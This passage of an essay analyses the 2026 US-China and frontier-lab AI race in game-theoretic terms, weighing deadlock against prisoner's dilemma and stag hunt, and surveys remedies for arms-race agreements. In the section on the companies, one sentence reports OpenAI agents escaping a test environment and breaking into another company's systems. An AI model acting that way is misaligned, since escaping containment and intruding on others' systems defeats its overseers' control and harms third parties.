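We know the two governments' preferences on AI almost entirely from public statements, because nobody outside them has their internal papers. American statements lean towards deadlock. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, a reporter asked President Trump whether it should. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He said the warnings were about "things that won't happen". In May he had put off signing an order on AI oversight, telling reporters that it might get in the way of the American lead, according to JBizNews' *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*. A clear lead and a low estimate of the danger are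 the two conditions that most easily produced deadlock in the previous section's models.

Yet these remarks do not satisfy the test. The reporter had asked about slowing American industry, and a president who thinks that China will carry on regardless would refuse to do that in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt as well. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, was likewise arguing against domestic regulation when he told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came closer to stating a ranking when he asked, in remarks carried by Fox News, how to "speed up innovation here at home and slow down our adversaries". That puts DC first, but DC comes first in deadlock, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken alike.

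The summits have not shown which game the rivals are in either. In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for handling AI incidents, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation, while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Before the leaders' next meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of reducing shared risks while continuing to compete, in a speech covered by The Straits Times (2026) in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. None of this counts against deadlock, because two governments that would rather race than pause can still both want a warning when something goes wrong.

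China's position is harder to determine. When a journalist raised the American executives' call for a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later, he spoke of strengthening safeguards to keep AI under control and of the United Nations as the main channel for governing it (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). He did not say on either occasion whether China would pause if the United States did.

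Washington is also divided. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of a new model, after a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its own. Sacks publicly objected that the country was abandoning its strategy for winning, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). So the government that talks most about speed has already held back its own companies, though it restricted access to their models, not how fast they could build new ones.

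Deadlock has a more careful defence than the president's. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, sees the main danger as a long period of ambiguity before general intelligence arrives, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period. Someone who accepts this can take the risks seriously and still have a reason to rank DD above CC, because a pause would prolong the most dangerous stage. But the argument depends heavily on transparency, and a verified pause might provide more of it than a race between secretive programmes. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects the race to make companies and countries cut corners on safety.

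Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. They think such a race would be so dangerous that a state should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. They add that the analysis holds even if this preference is mild. A mild preference does keep the same ranking of outcomes, but it makes restraint fragile. If mutual restraint (CC) is worth 3 and racing alone (DC) 2.9, with mutual racing (DD) at 1 and restraint alone (CD) at 0, a state should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will too.

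Katzke and Futerman are also describing what states would prefer if they accepted the danger, and Trump says he doesn't accept it. A government acts on its own estimate of the risk, so the United States could be in a deadlock according to Trump's beliefs and in a stag hunt according to Katzke and Futerman's. The prisoner's dilemma lies between these views. It best fits Bessent, who speaks of both shared risks and a contest for supremacy, if he is concerned enough about the risks to accept a pause. There is little evidence yet that he is, and deadlock looks like the more likely reading of the American position.

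### The companies

Company leaders have come much closer to answering the test. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). Amodei went further in September and called for a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

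In July, between those two appeals, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", which would rank DD above CD. They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

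A person can prefer racing to a mutual pause today, expect to prefer the pause once AI systems begin to design their successors, and sign the statement without contradiction. The signatures also don't show what the companies' staff as a whole think. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

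Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer slowing down together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. Both things are also true of a stag hunt. The games differ in whether a company would keep racing after its rivals had verifiably stopped, and the signatories' own explanations suggest different answers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. His colleague Micah Carroll feared a race in which no nation wins and everyone loses. If everyone would also lose when only one competitor kept racing, the game is a stag hunt.

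*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on shared safety standards. A voluntary slowdown would collapse in a prisoner's dilemma played once. His hope makes more sense in a stag hunt, or in a long race like the one Fudenberg and Koh modelled, where each firm can see the other speed up and respond.

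A sceptic can still argue that the companies are in deadlock and that their offers commit them to nothing, because a coordinated slowdown needs government help and Trump dismissed the idea within a day. He and his allies regard the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). However, OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That was a real sacrifice, but a company might make it to fix a security failure whether or not it wanted a mutual pause.

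Better evidence is possible for companies than for states, because a government can pass a law that binds all the companies, which is close to the guarantee in the test. A company that lobbied for a specific law, with penalties it could not escape, would reveal more about its preferences than one that endorsed an open letter. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies, and a company might oppose it for that reason alone. Amodei had earlier argued that if the democracies' companies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and because nobody could enforce an agreement. These two reasons imply different games. China is in deadlock if AI is so valuable to it that it would refuse even a guaranteed pause, but it may be in a prisoner's dilemma if the only obstacle is enforcement.

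## What each verdict means for an agreement

Agreements to stop racing fail for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to cheat. In a stag hunt, each side doubts the other. In chicken, the two sides contest who gives way. In deadlock, they have no common interest.

Downs and colleagues compared three strategies that a state can use to slow an arms race. It can act alone, for example by switching to defensive weapons. It can bargain tacitly, by tying its military spending to its rival's. Or it can negotiate a formal treaty. They argued that whether any of these works depends heavily on which game underlies the race. According to Aldana, who applied their work to AI, they also advised against pursuing all three at once, partly because the strategies can conflict.

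### When both sides would gain

For an agreement to hold in a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to make cheating unprofitable. A government can do this for companies by fining whoever breaks the agreement. States have no authority above them, so they have to punish one another, which works only if they expect to keep dealing with one another. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) notes that scholars have seen a prisoner's dilemma in arms levels, competing alliances and imperialism, and have looked to repeated dealings as a way to make cooperation possible.

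Suppose that each round of the game is followed by another with probability δ, and that each side threatens to defect forever after any breach. A side that keeps the agreement earns CC in every round. One that cheats earns DC once and DD from then on. Cheating does not pay if

δ ≥ (DC − CC) / (DC − DD).

If we treat the payoffs given earlier for the prisoner's dilemma as amounts (3 for DC, 2 for CC, 1 for DD), the threat works when the chance of another round is at least one half. Quick detection makes this condition easier to meet because it shortens each round. Downs and colleagues argued that if a state can see and answer its rival's move within a week, the race is best modelled as a new game every week. A cheat then gains only a week's advantage.

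Oye listed some practical obstacles. The payoffs must stay much the same from round to round, which is not true of a surprise attack and would not be true of an AI race that one side can win outright. Governments must also be able to reward restraint and punish cheating, but arms suppliers and defence planners often resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own. One of Oye's remedies is to divide a large deal into small ones. A buyer and seller exchanging thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil have less reason to cheat if they split the exchange into a series of payments and deliveries.

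Aldana suggests that a state in a prisoner's dilemma could also act alone, perhaps by banning AI weapons at home, to reduce what its rival expects to gain from developing AI. In a game played once, acting alone gives the rival its favourite outcome. It makes sense only as the first move in a repeated game, in which the state will resume the race if the rival does not show similar restraint.

An agreement in a stag hunt needs assurance more than punishment. Jervis pointed out that inspection helps when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, because inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. A state can also reduce the harm from misplaced trust. In the stag hunt given earlier, raising the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers the probability of cooperation that a hunter must expect from the other from one half to one third. Some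 American analysts around 1960 thought that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable rival has less to fear from holding back.

Agreement is harder in chicken because each side wants to look unable to give way. Oye warned that repetition can make this worse, since a driver may refuse to swerve today to build a reputation that will make the other swerve tomorrow. A promise to match the other's moves can help if it is credible. With the payoffs given earlier, the formula requires only a one-third chance of another round, but a threat of permanent collision is hard to believe from a driver who would rather swerve. Rivals may do better to agree in advance on a danger sign at which both will stop, so that neither has to stop first.

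### Why these remedies fail in deadlock

Verification can reassure a government that the other side isn't cheating, but a government with deadlock preferences would refuse to pause even if it were certain the other side would. If President Trump has deadlock preferences, a perfect system for monitoring Chinese data centres would not give him a reason to stop.

Repeating the game doesn't make cooperation sustainable either. With payoffs of 3 for DC, 2 for DD and 1 for CC, the formula requires δ to be at least 2, but δ is a probability and can't exceed 1. More generally, a side that always defects gets at least 2 in every round, whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to accept an agreement to cooperate that gives it 1.

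Unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and negotiation all fail when a side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. Unilateral restraint gives the rival its best outcome without requiring anything in return. Tacit bargaining offers restraint in exchange for restraint, which would leave a side that prefers mutual racing worse off. Negotiators can talk for years, as they did in the 1950s, without finding terms that both governments prefer to the race.

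Two sides in a deadlock may still be able to cooperate if their payoffs can change, or if they have options besides one particular pause and an unrestricted race.

### Changing the payoffs

Military technology can change the payoffs of an arms race. Jervis distinguished periods when attacking is easier than defending from periods when defending is easier. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, each side can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the race subsides. If attack has the advantage, a war is likely to be short and profitable for the winner, so a government that expects to win may prefer an arms race to a settlement.

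Beliefs about the technology matter as much as the technology itself. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, with fairly small losses, and before 1914 most European decision makers expected the next war to be the same. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

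But a deliberate shift to defence may not slow the rival. Downs and colleagues considered a defence that makes each of the rival's weapons 10% less effective, so that any given military result costs the rival roughly 10% more. A rival that settles for a 10% smaller result builds as many weapons as before, and one that settles for only 5% less builds more. Aldana also notes that it is hard to make AI investment look purely defensive, because the same systems have so many uses.

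Oye's alternative is to link the race to another issue. Suppose that two sides in deadlock also each gain *v* from trade, and each threatens to cut it off if the other races. If both carry out the threat, trade survives only under a mutual pause, which is then worth 1 + *v* instead of 1, while DC and DD are still worth 3 and 2. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if *v* is between 1 and 2, and a stag hunt if *v* is above 2. The rival may not believe the threat, though, because cutting off trade hurts both sides equally.

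A state can also try to change what its rival believes about the consequences of racing. Oye's example is SALT I, the first round of strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, which holds that each side is deterred from attacking as long as the other could still destroy it in response. Aldana likewise proposes persuading the public and political elites that AI could cause a catastrophe.

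This is the most direct response to a deadlock that rests on a low estimate of the danger, but it may not be enough. In the earlier example from Papenhausen's model, a government that raises its estimate of the risk from 1% to 5% moves from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma. It now wants an agreement, but it will still race until someone can enforce one. Inspection and penalties, which were useless in the deadlock, therefore become necessary.

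### Paying a rival to stop

A side payment can make a pause acceptable to a side that prefers to race, without changing how either side values the two outcomes. Suppose A values a mutual pause at 2 and a mutual race at 3, while B values the pause at 6 and the race at 2. A prefers the race, so it won't agree to a pause without a payment. Yet the pause is worth 8 to the two of them together, and the race only 5. If B pays A an amount *t* to pause, A receives 2 + *t*, which is better than 3 if *t* is more than 1. B keeps 6 − *t*, which is better than 2 if *t* is less than 4. Any payment between 1 and 4 therefore leaves both better off than racing.

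B would be wise to pay in instalments, since A could otherwise take the money and race. The wide range also gives A an incentive to exaggerate its reluctance, and even a government that privately wants the pause might pretend to be in deadlock to get paid for it. Jervis similarly argued that, in cooperation generally, the more a state visibly gains, the more its partner can demand for staying in.

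Side payments between the rivals cannot secure a pause in a symmetric deadlock. If each side values the pause at 1 and the race at 2, the pause is worth 2 in total and the race 4. A payment from one side to the other doesn't change the total, so it cannot make the pause better than the race for both. Money can therefore buy a pause only if at least one rival prefers the pause, or if a third party that fears the race is willing to pay.

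Exchanging concessions can succeed where money fails, because a concession may be worth more to the side that receives it than to the side that gives it up. Suppose each side can make a concession that lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 2. If they exchange these as part of the deal, the pause becomes worth 2.5 to each, more than racing. In an AI race, the obvious concession is a share of the benefits, and in Aldana's model full sharing was enough to end the deadlock. But a promise to share later is worth little if the winner's AI makes the winner too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise.

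### Narrower agreements and taking turns

Rivals who reject a general halt may still accept a limit on part of the race. In 1972, the SALT I talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a treaty restricting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. Neither limited how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries kept adding warheads. They were able to agree on defences and launchers even though something, whether deadlock or mistrust, prevented a deal on warheads.

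The cost of arming is a general reason to expect such deals. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the puzzle that rivals pay to arm when they could have negotiated the same outcome without the expense. If a race would not change the balance of power between two states, both would save money by agreeing to freeze that balance, even if neither wanted to disarm. The argument is weaker for AI, because each side also wants the technology for its own sake and racing gets it there sooner. It applies better to measures that don't affect the pace of development, such as the planned channel between the United States and China for AI incidents.

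Two states could also agree to take turns racing alone. In Aldana's example of deadlock, each would average (10.125 + 1.025)/2, or 5.575, which is better than the 4.9 each gets if both race. Taking turns does not help in every deadlock. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each state would average 1.5, which is worse than the 2 it gets if both race.

Even in Aldana's example, the state whose turn it is to hold back must be patient, because it gets 1.025 now instead of 4.9 in the hope of 10.125 next time. If any breach would end the arrangement for good, holding back is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 74%. An AI race may have no next round, because a state that has raced alone to superintelligence has no need to give its rival a turn. Tossing a coin to decide who goes first does not solve the problem, because although both states might welcome the toss beforehand, the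 loser would then prefer to race.

### One round and the whole race

A race can be deadlock in each round and a different game as a whole. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play rival companies in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A player earned 2.4 for choosing Unsafe alone, 2 if both chose Unsafe, 1 if both chose Safe, and 0.6 for choosing Safe alone. This is the deadlock ranking. Choosing Unsafe also moved a player 1.5 steps forward, compared with one step for Safe.

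The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split the prize. But the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

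Two players who always choose Safe can expect 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect 68 each before the risk of a setback, and 68 × (1 − *r*) after it, where *r* is the maximum risk. Mutual safety is therefore better once *r* exceeds 13.2%. The expected payoffs for players who make the same choice throughout are:

| Maximum risk | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game |
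|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma between 13.2% and 51.5%, but no group played at those levels. The labels are also approximate, because players could vary their choices. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could choose Unsafe once and win by half a step at little risk.

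Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main regressions, the average rate of Unsafe play was 56% at both levels. This is surprising if the players were thinking about the whole race. To prefer always Safe to always Unsafe, a player would need to be 68% sure that the other player was safe at the 60% level, but only 3% sure at the 90% level.

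The rate was 64% in the 10% group, although a figure caption in the paper gives the difference in the wrong direction. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and it had a much larger share of South African participants than the other groups. The difference was not significant once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

In an unplanned analysis, they found that players tended to follow their rival's last move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. The link was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a model that allowed for some pairs being more aggressive throughout. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-player race in August with seven language models. The models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% to 83%, and they had no shared pattern of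 response.

Copying the rival makes no sense in a single round of deadlock, where Unsafe is dominant. If people do copy their rivals, one side's visible restraint might lead the other to hold back too, even when each step of the race favours speed. But the participants were playing for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A government deciding whether to pause would have far more at stake, and its rival's recklessness could destroy it too.
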